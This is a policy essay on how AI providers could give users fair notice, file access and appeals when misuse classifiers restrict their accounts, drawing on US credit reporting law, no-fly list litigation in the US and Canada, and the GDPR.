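OpenAI's message about "multiple flags" could become the following. The dates and the kind of request are invented.

> Since 3 December, we have run an extra safety check on every request you send to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in ChatGPT and Codex. Answers may take longer, and some may not appear. The main reason is a series of requests for exploit code between 24 November and 2 December. An automated system made this decision. We have not found that you broke our rules. The check will end on 10 December unless you send more requests of this kind. We will tell you if the date changes. If you were doing authorised work, you can send us details now. If the check is still running on 17 December, a member of staff will review your account and read what you sent.

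The user learns the category, the period and the consequence, and can work out which project led to the notice. The notice omits the number of flags, the threshold and the conversations involved. The nine-day period is long enough that it doesn't reveal a single message, though a provider would need a longer period for someone who rarely uses the account.

OpenAI currently sets no fixed duration for these checks, so the end date would be a new commitment. The staff review comes in the third week of checks, as in the earlier cost example.

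An attacker would still learn something from what the notice leaves out. If he had asked for both exploit code and phishing emails, and the notice cited only the exploit code, he might conclude that the provider had missed the phishing requests. But Regulation B requires a lender to give only its principal reasons, and if a provider followed the same rule, he couldn't tell whether it had missed the phishing requests or given them less weight.

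## Opening the file and correcting it: credit reporting law

A notice explains why a company restricted someone, but it doesn't let that person inspect the records behind the decision or correct mistakes in them. Americans can do both with their credit files under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970. The act doesn't cover misuse scores that AI providers keep for themselves, but it could apply if providers began to pool them. Providers could also copy its detailed dispute procedure.

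### Who the act covers

The act mainly covers consumer reporting agencies. The three largest are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A company that sends information to an agency, such as a bank reporting a missed payment, is called a furnisher.

The agency produces consumer reports. The FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018) defines a consumer report as information bearing on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life that the recipient uses to decide whether the person qualifies for something, such as credit, insurance or a job. The definition also covers information a company uses to review whether a customer still meets the terms of an account.

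A misuse risk score fits much of this definition, since it bears on character and helps a provider decide who may keep an account. But it falls outside the act because the provider computes it for its own use and doesn't report it to anyone else. Even if the provider shared the score, the act excludes reports that contain only information about a company's own transactions or experiences with the person. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides, explains that this exclusion covers opinions, such as a creditor's description of an account as "slow pay". So if OpenAI told Anthropic that it considers a user dangerous, the message wouldn't be a consumer report if OpenAI based that opinion only on the user's conversations with OpenAI's models.

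The exclusion no longer applies once the score reflects outside information. If OpenAI raised a user's score because Anthropic had banned him, and then reported the score to Google, it would be passing on more than its own experience. Doing this once wouldn't make OpenAI a consumer reporting agency, because the definition covers only companies that do it regularly. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer Reporting Agencies* quotes an FTC commentary under which a creditor doesn't become an agency by giving information to a government investigation. An occasional referral to the police shouldn't make an AI provider one either.

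The act also lets companies under common ownership share information with each other about their dealings with a customer, so it wouldn't stop Google from restricting someone's email because of a flag in Gemini. It protects only individuals, so a firm that loses API access has no rights under it.

Microsoft's abuse scores are a harder case. They resemble consumer reports because the companies that receive them may rely on them when deciding whether to suspend someone. Microsoft could argue that it only analyses each company's own traffic on that company's behalf, but this argument would be much weaker if one score combined a person's activity in several companies' products.

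### When a vendor supplies the information

OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue to verify their identity. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply if a provider buys such checks from a vendor, depending on what the vendor supplies. Software that only compares a face with a passport photo reveals little about a person's character. A search of criminal records or sanctions lists is much closer to a consumer report. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the act covered TransUnion's sanctions alerts, which the company had disputed.

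Where the act applies, a provider that rejects an applicant because of the vendor's report must send them an adverse action notice. The vendor must let the applicant see the file and dispute it. The act does not cover the provider's own judgement of the applicant.

An Uber driver's recent case shows what this can achieve. In May 2024 a screening company, SambaSafety, sold Uber two reports that wrongly listed Tamia Cornelius's driving licence as "Withdrawn". Uber suspended her account, and she lost her only source of income. Exlitem, a legal news site, reported that she sued SambaSafety under the act and won about $680,000 from a jury in February 2026. She had a strong claim because official records can settle whether a licence is valid, but the verdict still came 21 months after the reports.

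### Shared lists of banned customers

Banks have pooled information on unwanted customers for decades. ChexSystems, a consumer reporting agency, collects reports of accounts that banks closed over problems such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and other banks consult it when someone applies for an account. The FCRA requires nationwide agencies that track cheque-writing history, such as ChexSystems, to give people a free copy of their file once a year on request. A rejected applicant can therefore find out which bank reported them and dispute the entry.

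In 2021, Uber and Lyft created a shared list of drivers banned over the most serious kinds of sexual misconduct or over a fatal assault. HireRight, a background-check company, runs the list. Fortune (2021) said this arrangement was meant to address potential legal concerns. Uber says participants must meet standards for accuracy, use the same categories and handle cases fairly.

According to HireRight's *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?*, the company that removed the driver is solely responsible for investigating the complaint. HireRight never sees the complaint and doesn't judge whether it is credible. Suppose a passenger accuses the wrong driver and Lyft removes him. If he disputes the entry, HireRight can ask Lyft whether it removed him over an allegation of sexual misconduct. It did, so the entry is accurate even though the allegation is false. Even a corrected entry may not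 get a driver reinstated. HireRight warns Uber drivers that it can't restore their driving status even if it fixes their background report.

A pooled list of AI bans would have the same weakness. The entry "OpenAI banned this person for suspected biological misuse" would stay true even if the person had done nothing wrong.

AI companies have not announced such a list, but they share information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, share jailbreaks, technical signs of cyberattacks and information about "potential threat actors". The last category could include particular users, but the forum doesn't mention a shared list of banned accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies also use the forum to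 detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Detecting it would be easier if they compared details of suspicious accounts.

The forum might become a consumer reporting agency if it kept a list of named people and its members used the list to decide who could have an account. The definition includes organisations that assemble information on people "on a cooperative nonprofit basis", and the forum is an industry nonprofit. Each member could rely on the exclusion for its own dealings with a user, but the forum could not because it has no dealings with users. A list of malicious code or network addresses would be much less likely to make the forum an agency, as it needn't concern any identifiable person.

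Providers have reason to want a shared list, since someone banned by one company can open an account with another. But sharing spreads mistakes. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million accounts, about 2,000 innocent people were still restricted after review. If four providers acted on the same list, those people could lose up to 8,000 accounts. A second provider might also treat a listing as independent confirmation of its own flag, even if both classifiers had misread the same kind of virology question.

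### From request to correction

Under section 609, an agency must show people everything in their file if they ask and prove who they are. It must also name the sources of the information and everyone who received a report in the past year (two years for employers). Staff must be available to explain the file, and the person can bring someone along. The agency doesn't have to disclose risk scores, although a separate rule lets people request their credit score. An AI provider that followed section 609 would have to show a user the flagged conversations but could withhold the risk score.

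Section 607 requires agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", even before anyone complains. This is a high standard, but it doesn't make an agency liable for every error. For a sanctions check, a reasonable procedure would compare dates of birth as well as names.

When someone disputes an entry, section 611 requires the agency to investigate free of charge within 30 days (the act calls this a reinvestigation). The agency must consider all the relevant information the person sends, and must also forward it to the furnisher within five business days. If the person sends something relevant during the 30 days, the agency can take up to 15 more days, unless it has already found the entry wrong or impossible to verify. It can drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, but must then explain why and say what information it would need.

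If the entry proves inaccurate or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. The agency has five business days to send the person the result and, on request, must describe how it investigated. The person can also have the agency notify anyone who received the entry in the past six months, or two years for employers. The agency can restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that the entry is accurate, and it must tell the person when it restores one. Someone who loses a dispute can add a statement to the file, which the agency may limit to 100 words.

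Section 623 bars furnishers from reporting information that they know or have reasonable cause to believe is wrong, and requires them to correct mistakes they discover. When an agency forwards a dispute, the furnisher must investigate it before the agency's deadline. People can sue a furnisher for neglecting this investigation, but only public authorities can enforce the general duty to report accurately.

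The act normally requires employers to give someone a copy of a consumer report before using it to act against them. A federal agency conducting a security clearance investigation can delay this if its head finds in writing that disclosure would, for example, endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Once that reason no longer applies, the agency must hand over the report with any classified parts removed. An AI provider that has to hide a restriction for a time could likewise put its reason in writing and disclose the restriction once that reason no longer applies.

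### TransUnion v. Ramirez

TransUnion sold lenders an alert that showed whether a customer's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others American companies may not do business with. Its software compared only first and last names.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to buy a car with his wife. The dealership ran a credit check and told him he was on a "terrorist list", although his name was only similar to one on it. His wife bought the car in her own name, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. Ramirez then asked the credit bureau TransUnion for his file. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021), the company's first mailing left out the terrorist-list alert. Its second disclosed the possible match but omitted the required summary of his rights. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

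Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021).

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has standing, which requires a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 members of the group to businesses during the period covered by the case. The Court held that this had harmed their reputations and that they could sue over the company's careless matching. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's internal files, as SCOTUSblog explains. Only Ramirez could sue over the defective mailings, since nobody had shown that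 the mailings harmed anyone else.

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their alerts later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Court replied that a serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction, but that these class members had asked only for money. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that TransUnion had violated a duty it owed to each of them. He also doubted that the risk was speculative, because TransUnion's business was selling reports and it had sent out almost a quarter of the class's reports within seven months.

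The distinction between storing and sending information works differently for AI accounts, because a provider can act on a score without sending it to anyone. A researcher who loses access to cyber capabilities suffers a concrete loss even if her flags never leave the company. But someone whose incorrect score hasn't yet led to a restriction would struggle to sue in federal court, even if Congress gave her a right to see it. A law on misuse scores would therefore need a regulator to enforce that right, or a state could allow claims in its own courts, which aren't bound by the federal rule on standing.

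A company can also appear to disclose a person's file while leaving out the part that matters, as in the first mailing to Ramirez. An AI provider would do the same if its data export didn't mark the flagged chats.

### How disputes work in practice

In 2012 the FTC reported on a study in which 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help and disputed the mistakes. One in five had a verified error and one in 20 had a serious one, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026). The study counted an error as verified only if an agency changed the report after a dispute, so it missed any real errors that the agencies refused to correct. In a follow-up published in 2015, nearly 70% of the people with unresolved disputes still believed their reports contained an error, though some may have been mistaken.

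Consumer Reports found a higher rate in 2021, when 34% of almost 6,000 volunteers reported at least one error. That figure is less reliable because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer and nobody verified their answers.

Many investigations of disputed entries are superficial. Agencies typically reduce a complaint to a short code, such as one meaning that the debt isn't the person's, and send it to the furnisher through an automated system. The furnisher then checks it against the same records that may have caused the mistake. ProPublica (2026) reported that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If they had handled every item themselves, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

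ProPublica also described the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit reports included her former husband's $240,000 student debt. The loan's account manager confirmed in a letter that she wasn't responsible. All three agencies still replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she sent the letter to TransUnion in a further dispute, the company replied by postcard that it believed the request hadn't come from her. She sued in January 2026.

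The CFPB sued Experian over similar failings in January 2025. It alleges that Experian failed to send furnishers all the evidence people supplied, and accepted furnishers' replies even when they were "improbable or illogical on their face", as Fortune reported. The bureau also alleges that deleted errors came back because Experian often failed to recognise a debt it had removed when a different company later reported it. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

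The CFPB dropped six other credit reporting cases after the change of administration but kept its case against Experian, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss the bureau's revised complaint. The CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* covers the case up to a January 2026 ruling on Experian's defences and lists the parties as still exchanging evidence.

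Outcomes of complaints sent through the CFPB have varied widely. The CFPB (2023) reported that the three agencies granted relief, usually a change to the credit report, on less than 2% of complaints in 2021, down from nearly 25%. The share rose again under closer supervision. ProPublica later found that Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025, as the administration cut back the CFPB. Equifax, which just before the cuts had agreed to a binding order to improve its dispute process, showed no similar decline.

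The agencies blame a surge in illegitimate complaints from firms that charge people to challenge accurate entries. That may explain part of the change, but the share of complaints with merit is unlikely to have fallen by 95% in a year. Outcomes probably also depend heavily on how carefully a company reviews complaints and whether a regulator is watching. An AI provider's appeal success rate could change for the same reasons.

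### Errors of fact and errors of prediction

Sheppard's dispute should have been easy to resolve because the lender's records could show who owed the money, but no record can prove what someone asking for exploit code intends to do with it. US courts have recognised a similar limit in credit reporting. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a student loan because the alleged mistake depended on an unsettled question of bankruptcy law. The court held that the act covers only inaccuracies that are "objectively and readily verifiable".

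An AI provider should therefore distinguish errors of fact, where its records are false or leave out something that can be checked, from errors of prediction, where the records are right but the conclusion about the user is wrong. Mistakes in calculating the score need a separate remedy.

| Error | Example | Useful evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | A vendor confuses the user with someone on a sanctions list | Date of birth or identity document | Delete the match and notify everyone who received it |
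| Hacked account | A thief uses a stolen password to ask for malware | Login records | Remove the flags from that period |
| Misread context | A penetration tester appears to be attacking a stranger's system | Contract or confirmation from the client | Correct the flags and record the permission |
| Faulty calculation | A coding error raises thousands of scores | A recalculation | Correct every affected score |
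| Wrong prediction | A virologist's questions resemble preparation for an attack | Her employer's confirmation, though it can't prove her intent | A fresh decision by a second reviewer |

Opening a file doesn't always reveal a faulty calculation. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports on a settlement with people whose scores Equifax misreported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022. The entries in a person's file could all have been correct. An AI provider has to find such errors through its own tests, because users can't see how it calculates their scores.

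The FCRA's rule that an agency must delete what it can't verify would work well for errors of fact. If a user says a thief sent the flagged messages and the provider has kept no login records, the provider should remove the flags. Attackers will also claim they were hacked, but a provider with good login records can check whether the messages came from the user's usual device, so the rule would give providers a reason to keep them.

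The same rule would work badly for predictions. Since nobody can verify another person's intent, a provider would have to delete every disputed score. In the earlier example, all 4,275 misusers who remained restricted after review could recover their accounts by filing a dispute.

An innocent person may be unable to show that her score was inaccurate. Suppose a provider puts accounts in a tier where it expects 68% to be misusing the service. If 32 of every 100 people in that tier are innocent, the estimate is correct, even though it is wrong to treat those 32 as attackers. An innocent virologist in the tier can show that the provider lacked information that sets her apart from others in it, such as her post at a research institute. She should have a right to submit that information and get a new decision. The provider can separately test the 68% estimate with random audits.

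The act's deadlines also need changing. A 30-day investigation would cost the researcher in the earlier example, who loses $80 of work each workday, about $1,700. Under the FCRA, an agency that deletes a disputed entry within three business days can skip much of the remaining paperwork. A provider could adopt the same incentive for hacked accounts and mistaken identities, which staff can often settle quickly.

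The 100-word statement may be more useful for AI accounts than for credit files. A penetration tester could write that she attacks systems only under contract and name someone who can confirm it. The provider would keep the statement with her account and show it to anyone who reviews a later flag. Since an attacker could write the same thing, the reviewer should check the statement before relying on it.

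## Hearing a challenge when the evidence is secret: the no-fly list cases

Unlike people disputing a credit report, who can usually read it first, people whom a government bars from flying often can't see the evidence against them. Disclosing it could identify an informant or reveal how an intelligence agency works. AI providers have a similar reason for secrecy, since their evidence could show attackers how to avoid detection. For about twenty years, courts in the United States and later Canada have been deciding how people can answer a case they know only in outline.

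### Suspicion as a ground for restriction

The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the country. Judge Raymond Fisher (2019) explained in *Kashem v. Barr* that federal agencies nominate people, the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center decides whom to list, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces the list at airports. The list is part of a larger terrorist watchlist. People who are only on the larger list can fly, but may face extra searches.

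The centre can put someone on the No Fly List if it has a "reasonable suspicion" that he poses one of four threats: terrorism against an aircraft, terrorism within the United States, terrorism against US government sites or staff abroad, or any other violent act of terrorism that he is able to carry out. The suspicion must rest on specific information, not a hunch. But the standard is low enough that a person can be on the list even if the government thinks he is probably harmless, as four American men pointed out when they challenged it in *Kashem*.

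The men argued that the government should need "clear and convincing" evidence to ban someone from flying. Neither side could point to a close precedent. Courts had required that much evidence for greater losses of liberty, such as deportation, and only reasonable suspicion for brief ones, such as a police stop. A flying ban is a smaller loss than deportation, but unlike a police stop, it has no end date. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the reasonable suspicion standard, mainly because Congress had told the TSA to stop passengers who "may be" a threat.

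AI providers have no such instruction from Congress, so they must decide how sure of misuse they need to be before acting. A provider could reasonably withhold one dangerous answer on suspicion alone. A permanent ban should require evidence that makes misuse more likely than not because, like a flying ban, it doesn't expire.

The men also complained that people can't tell from the criteria which trips, contacts or online activities will arouse suspicion. Fisher called this "a valid concern" but rejected the argument because the conduct the government alleged, such as weapons training with militants in Somalia, plainly fell within the criteria. A penetration tester whose authorised work is flagged would have a better case, since she couldn't tell from the work itself that it looked like an attack.

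### When the government would not confirm a listing

Travellers stopped at an airport can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Until 2015, DHS TRIP passed each complaint to the Terrorist Screening Center, which checked whether the traveller was on the No Fly List and still belonged there. DHS TRIP then wrote to say the review was over, but gave no reasons or assurance about future flights. It would neither confirm nor deny that the traveller was on the list, so he could find out only by buying another ticket.

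This secrecy could hide simple mistakes. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. He misread the instructions and ticked the wrong boxes, which put her on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She flew home to Malaysia, the United States revoked her visa, and she sued in 2006. The government fought the case for years, partly by arguing that it had to protect state secrets. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath.

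In *Ibrahim v. DHS* (2014), a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records and tell Ibrahim she was no longer on the list. The two sides were still in court in 2019 over her lawyers' fees, which came to more than $3 million. A reviewer could have found the mistake in minutes by asking the agent why he had listed her. When a user appeals a ban, AI providers should likewise ask the employee who imposed it why they did so, because an employee who means to order extra checks could select a ban by accident.

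Ten other travellers sued in 2010, in a case known as *Latif v. Holder*. Some had spent long periods apart from their spouses and children, and others had lost jobs or missed medical care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), applied the three-factor *Mathews* test and ruled that the old redress procedure was inadequate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* (2016), several courts had found by July 2016 that the procedure violated due process.

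The government had replaced it by then. As the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the travellers, explains in *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*, the government announced in April 2015 that it would tell US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list. Those turned away by an airline can now get a letter confirming that they are listed. If they ask for more, a second letter names the criterion for their listing and may summarise the evidence. They can reply in writing and submit their own evidence.

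Confirming a listing revealed little, because a traveller who can't board already knows something is wrong. The change also helped several plaintiffs directly, because the government told them after the *Latif* ruling that they were not on the list. But it didn't help foreign students like Ibrahim, and it applies only after someone has tried to fly.

Providers should not copy that last condition. A silently restricted user is never visibly turned away, as a traveler is at the airport gate, so any user should be able to ask whether the provider has restricted their account. Attackers could ask too, but they can already learn much of the answer by sending the same request from two accounts and comparing the responses. If the provider occasionally needs time to finish an urgent investigation, it could answer everyone after the same short delay, so that the delay doesn't reveal who is under investigation.

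### How much of the reasons to disclose

The four men in *Kashem* went through the new procedure and stayed on the list. Three received fairly detailed letters. One learned that the government was relying on a July 2010 FBI interview in which he had allegedly admitted distributing a terrorist preacher's lectures. He could dispute that account, and his lawyer had attended the interview. The fourth man learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. He could not tell whether the government had misunderstood a meeting or confused him with someone else.

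Fisher held that a listed person is normally entitled to all the reasons. The government may withhold one only if it meets two conditions:

1. the reason is classified and disclosing it would truly affect national security;
2. the government can't reduce the unfairness in another way, such as by giving the person an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

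The same conditions apply to classified evidence. The government should normally hand over the unclassified evidence itself, not just a summary. If the government withholds something, a court should make it explain what it withheld, why, and why a less drastic measure wouldn't work.

The men still lost. After reading the secret files, the judges decided that the government could not safely tell the fourth man anything more. The government had also given the men only summaries of its unclassified evidence, but the judges considered any error in doing so harmless because they weren't persuaded that the documents themselves would have helped. That conclusion is hard to test because the men couldn't show how a document would have helped them without seeing it.

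Still, the summaries had some value, because three of the four men knew enough to respond to the main allegations, although none submitted evidence with his reply. The main drawback is the work of separating secret from ordinary material, which the trial judge described as "exceedingly complicated" in national security cases. According to the ACLU (2019), the men had never been charged with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

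### Lawyers who can see the secret evidence

A lawyer with a security clearance can read classified evidence and challenge it, but usually can't discuss it with the client. This makes the lawyer less useful, but Fisher quoted an earlier ruling that "limited utility is very different from no utility". But he did not require the government to use cleared lawyers in *Kashem*, partly because the record didn't show that any of the men had a cleared lawyer.

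Canadian courts have gone further. Under the Secure Air Travel Act of 2015, the public safety minister can list anyone there are reasonable grounds to suspect will threaten transport security or fly somewhere to commit a terrorism offence. A listed person can appeal to the Federal Court, where a judge may hear secret evidence without the person or their lawyer present. The first people to appeal were Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai, whom the government had barred from flights from Vancouver to Toronto in 2018. Each had received a two-page summary of the case against him.

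The judge, Simon Noël, appointed two experienced lawyers as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court, to represent the men's interests in the closed hearings. According to *Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (Noël, 2021), the lawyers read the secret evidence and negotiated with the government over which passages it could disclose. During six days of testimony in Brar's case and three in Dulai's, they cross-examined an intelligence officer and a public safety official about how reliable the information was and what harm releasing each disputed passage would cause. The men then received documents with fewer redactions, along with new summaries.

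In the Federal Court's *Brar v. Canada* (2022), Justice Noël rejected one of the minister's two grounds for listing Brar because no evidence supported the claim that Brar would threaten transport security. He upheld the other ground, that Brar might fly to commit a terrorism offence, and reached the same result for Dulai, so both men stayed on the list. The minister had to show only that such travel was a reasonable possibility, so the court confirmed a suspicion and did not find either man guilty.

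The appointed lawyers were not the men's own lawyers, and they could make concessions that the men had no chance to discuss. In *Singh Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), the Federal Court of Appeal noted that the appointed lawyers had not argued in its closed hearing that the evidence was too weak. The court, which had read the evidence, thought they were right not to, but Brar and Dulai could not check this for themselves.

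The procedure was also slow. Noël (2022), in *Brar v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)*, called it "laborious, lengthy, and complex", although pandemic limits on access to secure rooms caused some of the delay. He thought Parliament should amend the Act to provide for such lawyers. The appeal court disagreed that the Constitution required this, because a flying ban is less drastic than deportation and some cases involve no secret evidence. But it warned that it would overturn a decision if a judge failed to appoint a lawyer when fairness required one. In February 2025, almost seven years after the government listed Brar, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear his case (*Judgments on Leave Applications*, 2025).

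The government and the appointed lawyers agreed that the testimony in Brar's case would also count in Dulai's, which made the second set of hearings shorter. This kind of agreement could matter more for AI providers, because a lawyer or technical expert who had already tested the classifier behind a group of flags could use what she learned in every appeal involving that classifier.

### Who makes the final decision

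Before 2015, the Terrorist Screening Center both compiled the No Fly List and decided whether complainants should stay on it. Under the new procedure, the center makes a recommendation, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can remove the person, keep them on the list or ask for more information. This adds a second decision-maker who can correct a mistake. But the TSA enforces the list and depends on the center for intelligence, so it is not independent in the way a court is.

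As a side effect, the change also sent challenges to the list directly to an appeals court, where federal law requires challenges to TSA orders to be filed, normally within 60 days. People who say they don't belong on the list therefore can't start in a trial court, which is better equipped to hear witnesses and establish facts. Fisher acknowledged the problem, but thought appeals courts could send a case back to the agency if the record was inadequate.

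In Canada, travellers first ask the minister's office to remove their names from the list. If the minister doesn't rule within 120 days, a deadline he can extend once by another 120 days, the name now comes off the list. The Federal Court can also order a removal itself.

An AI provider could adopt this default for milder restrictions, such as extra checks, which would end if nobody decided an appeal on time. Doing the same for restrictions on dangerous biology capabilities would encourage attackers to flood the appeals team and wait. Those appeals should go to an outside reviewer if the deadline passes.

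Canadian judges can consider evidence that the minister didn't have, because the question is whether the person poses a risk now. New evidence can therefore help either side. The appointed lawyers objected that the government had added far too much, but the appeal court replied that the government had submitted much of it in response to new evidence from the men and the appointed lawyers. The court would be more concerned if officials deliberately started with an incomplete file and filled the gaps later. A provider that finds new flags during an appeal should tell the user about them and judge the original restriction separately. Otherwise it could use later conduct to cover up an earlier mistake.

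### Burdens that courts consider too small

A due process claim requires a loss of liberty or property, and a group of American citizens who believed they were on the wider watchlist eventually lost on this point. They said being listed led to repeated searches and long delays at airports and borders, damaged their reputations and discouraged them from travelling. In the trial court, the government replied that these harms did not amount to a loss of liberty and that DHS TRIP was adequate anyway, but the judge ruled for the travellers (*Watchlist decision Elhady*, 2019).

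The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Elhady v. Kable* (2021). It held that delays and searches didn't take away the right to travel, since the travellers could still reach their destinations. It also rejected their reputation claim, partly because the government doesn't publish the watchlist.

Extra checks on an AI account impose a burden similar to the one in *Elhady*, since the user still gets most answers, only later. But the ruling is a poor guide for a provider, because it depended on a constitutional threshold below which the government owes a person no procedure. A provider can match the procedure to the burden. It should also consider how delays add up. A single one-minute delay is trivial, but a developer whose software sends thousands of requests a day may have to stop using the model if each one is delayed.

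### How AI accounts differ

The biggest difference is scale. In 2016 the FBI told Congress that about 81,000 people were on the No Fly List, fewer than 1,000 of them US citizens or permanent residents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 140 times as many accounts as there were people on that list. If an appointed advocate had spent one working day on each of the 398,000 appeals from that period, the work would have required about 3,100 people full time for six months. If only one appeal in a hundred depended on evidence the user couldn't see, about 31 people could have handled those appeals. Providers should therefore reserve advocates for serious restrictions that rest on secret evidence.

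The evidence is different too. Noël listed five kinds of information that the government wanted to protect in Brar's case: whom the intelligence service was interested in, its methods, its dealings with foreign agencies, its staff and internal procedures, and its human sources. An AI provider also has methods to protect, and may sometimes have a tip from another user or evidence linking several accounts. But most of its evidence is usually the user's own messages. Showing them to her exposes no informant, as long as the provider has checked that she wrote them.

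A provider might argue that she therefore needs no disclosure. Fisher accepted a similar argument about one of the men, whose letter omitted facts he already knew. The argument is weaker for someone with 200 conversations, because she can remember what she wrote without knowing which part looked suspicious. The first notice can give a category and a period, as in the redrafted message about exploit code. If she appeals a serious restriction, the provider should identify the conversations unless that would reveal too much about its detection methods. If it would, the provider could show her all her conversations from the relevant weeks, without marking the flagged ones, and ask about the project as a whole.

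Fisher's two conditions adapt well to this decision. The provider would have to explain how disclosing a particular item would help someone evade detection or endanger someone. It would also have to show that neither a summary of reasons nor disclosure to an outside reviewer would avoid that risk. A general claim that its methods are confidential would not be enough. For instance, the provider could disclose that it had linked the user to a banned account without revealing which technical signal connected them.

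A judge applied those conditions in *Kashem*, but a private appeal has no judge. If the provider alone decides what must stay secret, no one can check its claim that it has met both conditions. The outside reviewer should be able to see the withheld evidence, question the staff who produced it and order disclosure. The provider will reasonably want the reviewer to sign a confidentiality agreement, and could require her to read sensitive material on the provider's computers.

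People have more alternatives to an AI model than to a long-distance flight. A translator who loses Claude can use ChatGPT the same afternoon, which makes a hearing less urgent. This argument is weaker for a researcher who needs a capability that only one or two models have, or whose work is stuck in the restricted account. It would fail if providers shared a list of banned users and all acted on it. The Canadian appeal court linked the amount of procedure to the seriousness of the consequences, and a provider could do the same by checking what the user can realistically switch to.

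### Restoring access to end a challenge

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government put him on the No Fly List after he refused to inform on members of his religious community for the FBI, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024). His lawyers, Jenner & Block (2024), say the listing left him stranded overseas for four years. He sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and then asked the courts to dismiss his case as moot, meaning nothing remained to decide.

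In the earlier *Latif* and *Kashem* litigation, the government removed several plaintiffs from the list while they were suing, without promising not to put them back, according to Papers, Please! (2019), a site that campaigns for the right to travel. A removal lets someone fly again, but it can also stop a court from ruling on whether the original listing was lawful.

In Fikre's case, an official did promise that the government would not relist him "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held in March 2024 that this was not enough to end the case (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*). A defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. The government's promise covered only Fikre's past conduct. If he again attended the same mosque or refused to become an informant,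 that would be new information.

The government had warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified material. The Court was not persuaded, although Justice Neil Gorsuch called the judgment "provisional", according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. The government could still try to prove that it would not repeat the listing. Fikre could continue the lawsuit he had started eleven years earlier, but he had not won a ruling that the listing was wrong.

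An AI provider can do much the same outside court. Suppose it withdraws a penetration tester's cyber capabilities, she appeals with a copy of her contract, and it restores them with a one-line message. She can work again, but if the old flags still count and nobody has recorded her client's permission, her next assignment may trigger the same restriction. Her appeal also doesn't help other testers with the same problem, because the provider never had to decide whether its classifier misclassifies work like theirs.

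Restoring accounts before deciding their appeals can also distort appeal statistics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appeals deserve to succeed. If the provider decides them all correctly, it reports a success rate of 10%. If it restores 60 of those 100 accounts before reaching a decision and leaves them out of the count, it reports 40 successes in 940 appeals, or about 4%. Its original decisions would look more accurate even though it had made just as many mistakes.

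Users still benefit from quick restoration, and a provider that had to admit fault first would restore access more slowly. The provider should therefore restore access at once and explain the outcome within a fixed time, such as two weeks. It should say whether the flags were wrong, the restriction was too severe, new evidence changed the decision or the restriction expired, and whether the same work could trigger another restriction. The provider could close the appeal early if it removed the mistaken flags and recorded the user's permission on the account, because that would give her something close to the assurance that Fikre lacked.

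## Reviewing automated decisions: the GDPR

Fikre could sue only after the US government had stopped him from flying. European data protection law applies earlier, because it forbids companies from leaving some decisions entirely to software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and it binds American AI providers when they offer their services to people there. It protects individuals, such as a freelance penetration tester in Lyon, but not companies that lose their API access.

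The law is less clear about end users whom OpenAI knows only by a safety identifier. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. OpenAI could argue that this applies to a pupil it blocks in the homework app, but the argument is much weaker if his messages mention his name and school.

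### The questions in Article 22

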